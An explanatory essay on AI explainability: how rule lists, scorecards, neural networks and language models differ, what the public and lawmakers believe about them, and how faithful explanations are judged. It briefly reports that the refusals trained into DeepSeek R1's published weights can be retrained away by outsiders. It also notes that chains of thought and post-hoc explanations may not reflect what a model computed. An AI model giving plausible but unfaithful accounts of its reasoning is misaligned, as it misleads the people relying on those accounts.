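# How public misconceptions about AI models shape demands for explanation

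## What an AI model contains and what explaining it can mean

Explainability is the capacity to give a person an understandable account of why an AI system produced an output. People ask for such accounts when a lender turns them down or a chatbot gives strange advice, and lawmakers in several countries have made some of them compulsory. What people expect to hear depends partly on what they think AI systems contain. Many think that a system looks up stored answers or follows rules written by a programmer. Both beliefs are misconceptions about current AI in general. A misconception here means a belief that is false, or that is true of one part of a system but mistaken for the whole. The demand for explanations may rest on these misconceptions, but it may also have reasons that would remain if people understood the systems correctly. Judging which is the case requires knowing roughly what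 the systems contain.

### Three systems that could refuse a loan

Suppose a lender wants software to decide on credit card applications. The simplest choice is a list of if-then rules. A credit officer might write one rule to refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year and another to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. Anyone who opens the system can read these rules, more or less in the officer's own words, and a refused applicant can find out which rule led to her refusal. The officer might also be able to tell her why the limit is 40% and not 50%, which the file doesn't record.

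A scorecard gives points for particular features and adds them up. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classes it among the models that are interpretable by design. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) derive a small scorecard from a formula for the risk of default. The formula multiplies three features, each raised to a power: credit utilization (the share of the credit limit that the applicant already uses) to the power 1.4, months employed to the power −0.9, and age to the power −0.4. A positive power means that the risk rises with the feature, a negative power means that it falls, and the size of the power shows how strongly. Rescaled so that the strongest feature is worth 5 points, the powers give 5 points for high utilization, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age. An applicant who uses much of her limit and has not worked for long, but is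 not young, scores 5 + 3 + 0 = 8. The threshold is 6, so the scorecard flags her.

Anyone who opens this system sees a table of three lines. In a real scorecard of this type, the numbers 5, 3 and 1 are calculated from data on earlier borrowers, not written by a person. A scorecard can therefore be a learned model, and it is readable because it is small. The same paper shows a loan-default equation that multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own power. No customer could follow it, even though the whole equation is visible. The paper then cuts it down to seven features and keeps only the direction of each effect, so that it fits in a sentence. This simplified version is a different model, which can still predict default well but rank particular applicants differently from the original.

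The lender's remaining option is a trained neural network, which passes the applicant's data through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum after a small fixed adjustment. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output. A network that takes in 40 facts about the applicant and has two layers of 100 units and a single output contains about 14,100 weights (4,000 + 10,000 + 100). A person who opens the file sees those numbers, and any computer can use them to reproduce the decision exactly. But the file has no separate line for employment, because the number of months employed feeds into all 100 units of the first layer and, through them, into every later calculation.

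Many credit models combine hundreds of decision trees and, like neural networks, leave no table of coefficients for a regulator to read, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes. People usually call such a system a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how one leads to the other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers, experts in the field and ordinary users each find different things opaque.

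### How a language model is trained and produces text

Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that process text. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced one to 200 lines of code and 4,192 weights. The model trains on a list of about 32,000 first names. Its units of text, called tokens, are the 26 letters and one marker for the beginning or end of a name.

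The weights start as random numbers. The program takes a name, say "emma", and at each position the network assigns each of the 27 tokens a probability of coming next. The program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Blind guessing gives each token a probability of 1/27, for a loss of about 3.3. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After 1,000 names, the loss has fallen to around 2.37, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 9% for the right token on a typical prediction, compared with under 4% for blind guessing.

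To produce text, the program freezes the weights and feeds the start marker into the network. The network returns 27 probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it draws the end marker. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The program produces names such as "vialan" and "karia". No rule or stored entry explains why it wrote "karia". The weights made each letter likely enough to be drawn, and the program happened to draw it.

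Large models use the same loop. Their tokens are mostly words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and Karpathy puts their training text at trillions of tokens and their weights at hundreds of billions. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, and after that by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text before the answer. The same loop produces this text token by token, so the presence of a chain of thought does not establish whether it reports what the network computed.

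### The weights, the text in front of the model, and outside sources

Language models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, especially famous passages and boilerplate, so the idea that they look things up has some basis. Most of their output, however, is not copied this way. Lin writes that training produces an approximation to how language continues in a given context, not "a table of canned completions". The lookup idea fits the product built around a model better than the model itself, because a product can draw on information from several places.

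When a customer asks a chatbot what her bank charges for an overdraft, the figure can come from the model's weights or from its context. The weights are a lossy compression of the training text. They contain no entry for the bank's fees and reflect nothing that happened after training ended. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, and its length is limited. It can include the bank's fee list if she pastes it into the chat, or if the product can search the web and software around the model fetches the page. Otherwise the figure comes from the weights alone. The answer might be identical either way, but she has a source to check it against only if the fee list was in the context.

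Chatting does not alter the weights either. A product that seems to remember a user from last week stores notes outside the model and inserts them into the context. The company may, however, also keep logs of the chats and use them in later training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Lending software has the same structure. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that companies usually surround the model with business rules, such as lists of customers to block or let through. So a rule written by a programmer may indeed have refused the applicant, before or after a neural network scored her.

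### Why the program code reveals little

Karpathy's 200 lines contain everything needed to train and run the model, but no names. If someone replaces the training file with a list of cities or a collection of short poems and changes nothing else, the resulting model produces those instead. The code determines how the weights change during training and how the program uses them afterwards, but the model's output depends on the weights, which depend on the data.

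In January 2026, the social network X published the code that selects posts for its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the system uses an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1. Elon Musk, the owner of X, called the release a victory for transparency, but researchers told Engadget that it did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann notes that in earlier releases, a reader could see a preference for Musk's posts directly in the code. Now a trained ranking model controls the selection, and if it favours anyone's posts, that bias is in its weights and cannot be read in the code.

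Code is still useful because it can show which facts about a person enter the model, which filters apply and what quantity training is designed to improve. The refused applicant could learn from it that her postcode is among the inputs, but not whether her postcode affected the decision.

### Four things people may mean by an explanation

Suppose the lender uses the neural network, and it refuses the applicant who scored 8 on the card. If she asks why, the lender could give her the code and the weights. With a programmer's help, she could rerun the decision and confirm that the network refuses her, which would rule out a clerical mistake, but she wouldn't find a reason stated anywhere in the files.

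More likely she wants to know what in her application led to this particular refusal, and perhaps what would have had to be different. With the scorecard, anyone can work that out by hand. Lower utilization would have brought her from 8 points to 3, and longer employment would have brought her to 5, so either change alone would have put her under the threshold. The network has no such table. The lender has to run a separate method that probes the network from outside, and the result is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that is produced after the fact rather than read from the model itself. It may show how much each input contributed to the refusal (feature attribution) or what would have had to differ for the lender to accept her (a counterfactual explanation).

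Even a correct list of reasons can leave her dissatisfied because "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, as Martens and colleagues observe. Short employment may have counted against her only because earlier borrowers with short employment defaulted more often. It need not cause default, and the reason the two are linked in general may not apply to her.

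The reasons also don't show whether the lender should be using this model at all. To judge that, she would need documents about how the developer built the system, what data went into it, how often it errs and for whom. Developers publish some of this information for general-purpose models in documents called model cards. Such documents might show that the network refuses one in ten of the people who would have repaid, but not whether she is one of them.

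An explanation could also describe the internal computation, the steps by which the network turned the applicant's data into a score. Interpretability researchers study what a trained model computes internally, and they call the work mechanistic when it aims to identify those steps, as circuit tracing does in language models. Such an account might reveal something that neither the lender nor the developer knew, such as that the network was inferring applicants' gender from their spending and using it. It would help the applicant only after someone had translated it into terms she could use, and it would not show who had tested the system or how.

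These differences hardly show in a system of written rules. The code of an if-then list is also the computation, and the rule that applied is also the reason, so a person who has one of them has them all. Only the documents about testing are separate. Someone who pictures every AI system this way will expect a single thing called "the explanation" and may conclude that a company that doesn't produce it is hiding it. That suspicion is reasonable for a rule list or a short scorecard, but a company's failure to produce "the explanation" of a neural network doesn't imply that it is hiding one, though it may be hiding other things.

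### Explainable, interpretable, faithful

The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Afroogh and colleagues complain that it has no agreed definitions and that many writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of a model, including why it generated a particular output. The last part of that definition overlaps with explainability. A usable distinction is that interpretability concerns the model's inner workings, while explainability concerns the account a person receives. A lender can have either without the other. It might send clear and accurate letters about a network whose inner workings nobody understands, or own a fully visible 42-feature equation that is useless to its customers.

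A post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model, so it can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation seems to a human reader. Martens and colleagues give an example from lending in which the explanation cites "employment stability" even though the model does not use it. The applicant would struggle to notice the error, because a short time in a job sounds like something that would worry a lender.

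*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion for whether an explanation is faithful. Reading it should make someone better at predicting what the model will do with similar cases. If the letter attributes a low score to short employment, then a longer employment record should improve the score, and if it doesn't, the letter was wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The explanation must predict the effect of such changes within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind that the model's training covered. The second condition matters because a model may respond erratically to, for example, an application with the employment field deleted, and that response would show little about how it treats real applicants.

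Afroogh and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can ever meet the standard. They argue that if a second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box, so an explanation of a black box is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a serious objection to any attempt to reproduce a whole model in simpler form, but it seems too strong for a claim about a single decision. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant, "With two more years in your job, the system would have accepted you." That leaves out nearly everything about the network, but the lender can check it by changing one number and running the model again.

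## How the public pictures AI systems

Few people who ask for an explanation know much about weights or training, so they fit the answer into some other picture of the system. The most direct figures on that picture come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults by two American organizations, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. The sample was weighted to represent the country, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. The organizations' own analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but they also released the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by the education researcher Punya Mishra, uses that data to work out what people believe about the technology itself.

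### Looking up the answer

Most respondents (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text. The pollsters also asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, and 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% chose the answer that Mishra scores as correct, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it learned. Of the rest, 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer.

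Random guessing among four options would give 25% correct answers, so 28% doesn't suggest widespread knowledge. But the respondents can't all have been guessing, since more than seven times as many chose the database as chose the human writer. Many people evidently picture something like a search engine.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this misconception. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% the database. Frequent users did better on a different question, about how AI systems learn to write. Of all respondents, 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Mishra doesn't account for the remaining 5%. Older people leaned towards the programmers' rules. Perhaps frequent users have learned from the news that companies train models on books and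 websites, while nothing on the screen shows them how the chatbot arrived at a particular sentence.

Each of these pictures suggests a different kind of explanation. A customer who believes her bank's chatbot looked up the overdraft fee will want to know where it found the figure. If she thinks it follows a script, she may want to know who wrote the script. If she thinks it guesses words, she might ask how often it guesses wrong.

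Mishra worries that picturing a chatbot as a database leads people to trust it too much. That is plausible, because a database lookup that finds no entry fails rather than inventing one. Only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI makes things up; 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. But Mishra does not report whether the respondents who chose the database were also the ones who didn't know what "hallucination" means, or whether they trusted chatbots more than others did.

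### Weak points of the survey

The respondents had to choose among ready-made answers. Someone who had never thought about the matter could pick "database" because it sounded computer-like, so 45% probably overstates how many would describe a chatbot that way unprompted. But the belief itself is not an artefact of the options. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) collects several earlier studies in which even programmers believed that chatbots work from a database. In one, information retrieval was the most common idea that students had of assistants like ChatGPT. In another, users of a chatbot for finding information expected decision trees or database lookups.

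A more serious difficulty is that many chatbots now do search the web. In April 2025, pollsters at Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 37% of Americans used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, and warned that such tools are "text generators, not search engines". Quinnipiac University (2026) later put the share at 51%, and by then the warning was less accurate. *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who mainly encounters AI through these summaries has good reason to associate it with looking things up. She would still be wrong about the "exact answer", since a model writes the summary and can misstate what the pages say.

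O'Brien and colleagues treat a misconception as relative to a particular tool. Expecting a chatbot to run code, for example, may be mistaken or correct depending on the subscription and the year. In 500 programming conversations with a chatbot that had no web access, they found users who apparently thought it did. Pasting in a web address is one sign of this, although the researchers concede that such a user may only have been testing what the tool could do. An earlier study they cite had firmer evidence, because programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches when the logs showed that web search was off.

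The survey also asked only about chatbots, not about lending software, where programmers may indeed have written some of the rules. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbots are what Americans most often think of first when they hear "AI", while about one in ten name robots or science fiction.

### Six beliefs that are partly true

Even the answer that Mishra scores as correct describes only part of what happens. Lin's list of misconceptions about language models begins with the belief that they are "just next-token predictors". He accepts that they predict the next token but objects to the word "just". A respondent who chose the guessing option may have understood the technology well or been dismissing it, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

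Lin calls such beliefs folk theories, meaning informal accounts that people use to make sense of how a system works. Researchers and policymakers hold them too. Some started as careful comparisons with a limited purpose. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web to make a point about compression. Emily Bender and her co-authors used "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a wide-ranging criticism of large models, including where their data comes from and the harm their text can do. Other people then repeated the phrases as complete descriptions. The table gives Lin's six misconceptions, several of which pair two opposite errors.

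| Belief about language models | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| They are just autocomplete | They learn from predicting the next token | Later training changes the predictions, and products connect models to tools |
| They produce the average of the internet | Training fits the most common patterns in the text | The model also learns rare patterns, and blandness often comes from settings the company chose |
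| They only repeat memorized text | They reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during a chat | A product may store notes and logs outside the model |
| Fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves |
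| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They handle many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task doesn't prove feelings, and lacking a body doesn't prove parroting |

The survey's most popular wrong answer, that a model looks up answers in a database, would be close to right for GeneGPT. GeneGPT is still a language model that predicts the next token, but it can also query the databases of a US government centre for biotechnology information. On a test of genomics questions, it scored 0.83 out of 1, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

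The row on fine-tuning is directly relevant to requests for an explanation. For example, a user who asks the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the 1989 Tiananmen protests may get a refusal. In the official app, as Lin describes it, separate filters monitor the conversation and can cut off or overwrite an answer, but the model's developers also trained refusals into the weights. "A programmer wrote a rule against it" may therefore explain some refusals but not others. Because DeepSeek has published the weights of this model, R1, outsiders could retrain it to answer such questions while keeping most of its ability to reason. When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from training.

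Lin's argument is weaker in the last row, because there he takes a side in a dispute. He states that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness, then concludes that his framework doesn't settle whether they understand or have agency. Someone who disagrees with him about understanding may know exactly how training works but have a different view of what understanding is, and describing the mechanism won't correct that view.

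### Publishers' rules for authors

Lin then applies the list to the rules that academic publishers and psychology associations had for authors in April 2026. The publisher SAGE warns that language models could reproduce "significant text chunks" from existing sources. Lin thinks this encourages the lookup picture and distracts from the more common problem of models borrowing an argument or a structure without copying the words. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organization running a generative AI will likely have access to whatever they enter. In Lin's view, this treats all products alike, although some keep logs and others don't. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) says that models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", which he reads as a version of "just autocomplete".

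Some of these readings seem harsh. Models can produce such content, and the APS sentence contains no stronger claim. An author about to paste a confidential manuscript into a commercial chatbot is also better off assuming the company can read it. The rules give sound advice even where they rest on a crude picture of the technology. Lin reports no detectable difference between journals with and without AI policies in how much AI-assisted writing they publish, but he has no evidence that a better description of the technology would have made the policies work.

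His criticism is more convincing where SAGE and the APS assert that models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. An editor can require disclosure without making such a sweeping claim, though much of the public would probably agree with it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026; a different Lin) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI. In the public group, 74% strongly believed AI incapable of creativity, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through university email lists and Reddit, so the percentages are rough. Loakman and Lin also point out that the two groups may have meant different things by creativity. A system that combines words in new ways is creative if creativity means producing unusual ideas, but not if it requires an intention.

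### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how easily people change their beliefs about whether a chatbot has a mind. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI. Some watched no video, and the others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three had the same introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. The rest of each video presented the models as machines (the steps by which they generate text), as tools (the tasks they suit) or as companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

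People who watched the companion video rated the capacities of AI models at 2.76 on average, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings to both cognitive capacities like reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but hardly anyone in any group thought that a model gets tired or hungry. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, which suggests that viewers drew further conclusions of their own.

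The machine video, a short lesson on how a language model generates text, did not lower people's ratings of the model's mental capacities, which stayed about the same as without any video. Ratings of emotional capacities may already have been too low to fall much, but cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Watching any of the videos did make people more confident in their ratings (4.95, against 4.47 for those who watched none). Together, these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct the public's picture of AI with a short explainer.

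In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect from the companion video. This time participants also answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as the chatbot about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only with the self-contradictory answers, where its viewers went along with the chatbot 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. People's beliefs about a system appear to be only loosely connected to how much they rely on it, at least in a quick quiz with nothing at stake.

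Research on the metaphors people choose for AI is consistent with the companion result. Chen and colleagues mention earlier surveys in which people likened AI to tools or genies. Lin reports that Myra Cheng and her co-authors found, in nationally representative data, that such metaphors follow regular patterns and are related to trust and adoption, and that people increasingly see AI as warm and human-like. That trend doesn't fully match the two rounds of the video experiment, in which ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over nine months while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed. However, warmth and reasoning ability are different things, and Chen and colleagues changed how they screened participants between the rounds.

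Lin also cites focus groups in which Zhuo Li, Nuri Kim and Chen Lou reconstructed laypeople's folk theories of chatbots and showed how these theories shape the way people deal with chatbots. One such belief, that a model can accurately report its own reasoning, matters a great deal for explanations. O'Brien and colleagues describe a developer who asked a language model why it had suggested certain code and was sure that the answer would be faithful. He was treating the model like a colleague who can report his own reasons, though people may overrate how well colleagues do that. This is a single anecdote, but anyone who shares the developer's belief will think that an explanation is always available on request, and may accept a plausible one in place of a faithful one.

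### Predicting an algorithm without knowing its inside

A wrong picture of AI sometimes leads to the right expectations. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a Public First poll of Americans in which many respondents thought of AI models as like a traditional computer, good at maths and poor at sounding sympathetic. At the time, the pollsters called this almost the opposite of the truth. Language models have since become very strong at mathematics. A person in 2024 might have expected AI to be good at maths because computers are. The same reasoning now gives more accurate predictions, even if that person has learned nothing about how the models work.

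Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested how well people can predict what an algorithm will do. They showed 1,250 Americans a social media feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. After practicing with feedback, participants saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would place higher. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

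The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if its guiding idea came readily to mind and formed a single concept, and if the person and the algorithm applied that concept in the same way. Five of the algorithms met all three conditions, and participants predicted these with 85% accuracy on average, compared with 54% for the other twenty. The complexity of the software made little difference. People did well with one of the five, which ranked posts by writing quality as judged by GPT-4o, a large language model. They did badly with a program that only counted first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone thought of pronouns.

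A person can predict GPT-4o's ranking without knowing how the model works. She could even believe that it looks up quality scores in a database, as long as she realizes that the feed puts well-written posts first. Mistakes about what the algorithm ranks by hurt predictions much more. Participants who had identified this completely were right 97.5% of the time, while those who had it entirely wrong averaged 55%, barely better than chance.

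About 8% of participants, however, scored 80% or more with a theory that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all, usually because two features happened to be correlated. In the pairs of posts that the researchers compared, ranking by likes agreed perfectly with ranking by replies, so a person who wrongly believed that replies decided the ranking could still score very well. Two participants with the pronoun-counting algorithm were right almost every time by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old.

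A mistaken belief that happens to predict a system's behaviour works only as long as the coincidence holds, and it is little help to someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose a loan applicant believes that the lender's network marks down people from her neighbourhood, when it actually responds to high credit card utilization, which is common there. She will predict most refusals among her neighbours correctly. But she won't find out that paying down her card might get her accepted, and she will suspect the lender of the wrong kind of discrimination. Popowski and colleagues note that people often need to know an algorithm's internals to detect its errors, but not to predict its usual behaviour. They also tested only fixed algorithms, not personalized feeds, where people may have less evidence to base predictions on.

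### What people think developers know

People who don't know how a chatbot works may still assume that someone at the company does. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, an essay on an online forum about AI, argues that the general public still believes a human deliberately programmed everything ChatGPT can do and understands how it does it. The author admits to having no hard data and relies on conversations with people who don't follow AI and on phrases like "it's been programmed to" in online discussions.

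Several readers who talk to outsiders about AI reported the same experience in the comments, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also written that people outside the field are often surprised. Other readers thought the public's picture was less definite than the essay suggested. A software developer argued that ordinary users don't expect programs to do exactly what someone wrote, because the software they use changes constantly and sometimes breaks for no visible reason. Another commenter went further, saying that many people see a computer as a magic box and never consider that it has parts someone could understand. The title also drew criticism because developers know a good deal about training and can predict much of its effect, even if they can't trace the steps behind a particular answer.

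A brief search found no survey that asked whether the public assumes developers know what is in their AI systems. The closest figures are from Searchlight's question about how AI learns, to which 56% of respondents answered either programmers' rules or typed-in answers. Most of those people would presumably say that developers know what is in the system, since they think the developers or their staff put it there. The 39% who knew that models learn from text could easily assume the same, because people naturally expect engineers to understand what they build. Dupont and colleagues found that only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work, but that question was about the respondents' own knowledge.

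People who assume that developers fully understand their AI systems will more readily suspect a company of withholding an explanation. According to the essay, people would worry more about AI, and be more willing to support regulation, if they learned that nobody fully understands these systems. If so, correcting this misconception would strengthen the demand for explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

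## How lawmakers and officials picture AI systems

Lawmakers decide what companies must explain, so their picture of AI has more effect than most people's, but researchers know much less about it. Nobody seems to have asked the members of any legislature what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt, the question that 28% of Americans answered correctly. The direct evidence consists of polls in which politicians rate their own understanding. Other studies cover what witnesses told lawmakers, how official documents describe AI, and how scholars of government write about it.

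### Politicians' ratings of themselves

In May 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 108 members of the UK Parliament. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 23% felt they understood what AI means for citizens and society. This figure measures how confident MPs were that they understood AI's effects, not how much they knew. An MP may understand what a wrongly refused benefit does to a constituent but have no idea how the software works. Verdict, a news site, adds that fewer than one in ten of the MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI.

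Many American local politicians also feel poorly informed about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Across both rounds, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two rounds. This suggests that many politicians support regulation without feeling that they understand what they would be regulating, which is not irrational, since people can want food inspected without knowing any chemistry.

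Lawmakers' ratings of their own AI knowledge are a poor substitute for a test. Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem* quotes members of Congress who rated themselves from 1 to 10. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself about 1.5 and Representative Nancy Mace "eight or nine", but either rating could be badly wrong. In the video experiment with laypeople, even the companion video made viewers more confident.

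Lawmakers who use AI may still misunderstand how it works. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 use it in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Among the general public, though, regular users were about as likely as anyone else to think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

A survey of US state legislators came a little closer to testing how lawmakers picture AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices. They asked about prior knowledge of AI but gave everyone a definition first, so the answers don't show what the legislators would have pictured without it. The paper mainly reports opinions. For example, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

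DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, state that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new AI technology is safe and must therefore depend on experts. This is probably true, but they treat it as a premise and did not measure it. If it is true, policymakers' views on safety depend largely on which experts advise them.

### What senators heard

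*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines from their testimony into themes, and found that three ideas recurred.

One picture was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company wanted to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. In the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat.

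Some speakers also described AI as unstoppable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said it couldn't be put back. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the situation to a gold rush and predicted that the pause some experts had called for wouldn't happen.

The remaining idea, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building AI that promotes American values, and that regulation should be light enough to protect innovation and the country's lead. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned the senators against China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

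Leach argues that industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators took them up. The quotations about benefits fit that account, but the others fit it less well. In the first hearing, Senator Booker mentioned the genie and Senator Coons spoke about China. Dally mentioned the genie in the third hearing, and Gupta spoke about China in the fifth. Senators and executives may have picked up these ideas from the same sources. The industry's share of the witnesses is also smaller than the paper suggests. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses and classes only eight purely as technology industry, with another five having partial or past ties to it.

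None of the three ideas is about how a model works. A senator could hold all of them whether they believed that ChatGPT looks up its answers or knew how OpenAI trained it. However, Leach was looking for ideas about progress and the public interest, so senators may have described the technology in passages that didn't fit these themes. The transcripts are public, so a researcher could check. Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, also analysed hearings, from a European Parliament committee on AI, but studied how members understood bias and discrimination.

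Leach's own account of the technology is open to dispute. Leach says that AI models copy "rather than learning or understanding", by identifying patterns in their training material. Although it mentions patterns, this account is close to one of the misconceptions Lin lists, that models only repeat memorized text.

The hearings may still have influenced what lawmakers thought they could reasonably demand. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. A duty to explain loan refusals fits that description well. A senator who thinks that AI is unstoppable and that strict rules would help China might like such a duty because it doesn't restrict AI development. This is only a conjecture, and Leach doesn't make it, but if it is right, lawmakers had a reason to support explanation duties that didn't depend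 on what they believed was inside a model.

### Definitions that compare AI with people

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared how 40 policy documents define AI with the definitions that AI researchers prefer. Fifteen of the documents gave recommendations about AI without defining it. The paper distinguished definitions that measure a system against humans from those that measure it against an ideal, such as achieving a specified goal. Of the definitions in the policy documents, 57% measured systems against humans, but in a survey of 86 researchers, 65% preferred an example that measured them against an ideal. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the definitions that researchers wrote themselves, although only 18 researchers wrote one.

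The sample makes it hard to say whether this is, as it appears to be, a gap between people who know the technology and people who don't, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents. Microsoft wrote "capable of learning from experience, much as people do", and a trade association of technology companies wrote "inspired by the human mind".

Lawmakers can also compare AI with humans without misunderstanding how it works. A committee of the UK House of Commons described AI as statistical tools and algorithms that combine to form, in part, software that simulates human behaviour such as learning and reasoning. Krafft and colleagues rightly cite this as an example of defining AI by reference to humans, but it is also a reasonable short description of a trained model.

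They worry most about which systems a definition leaves out. If lawmakers picture something humanlike, they may write rules for future machines and overlook software already in use. In earlier research on city technology policy, some of the same researchers had found that government employees didn't regard automated licence plate readers, or software that compares booking photos, as AI. Among 98 AI researchers, 80% agreed at least somewhat that the plate readers were AI, and 74% that the photo software was. The finding about the employees is the closest to direct evidence of what officials picture, though it covers only what they call AI. It matters for explanations because an official who thinks this way might not apply an "AI" rule to a plate reader that has flagged the wrong car, or to the three-line credit scorecard.

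Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. That definition describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, with "varying levels of autonomy". The EU's AI Act has since adopted similar wording. Later work on how officials described a newer kind of system finds fault even with this definition.

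### Words for human thought in documents about agents

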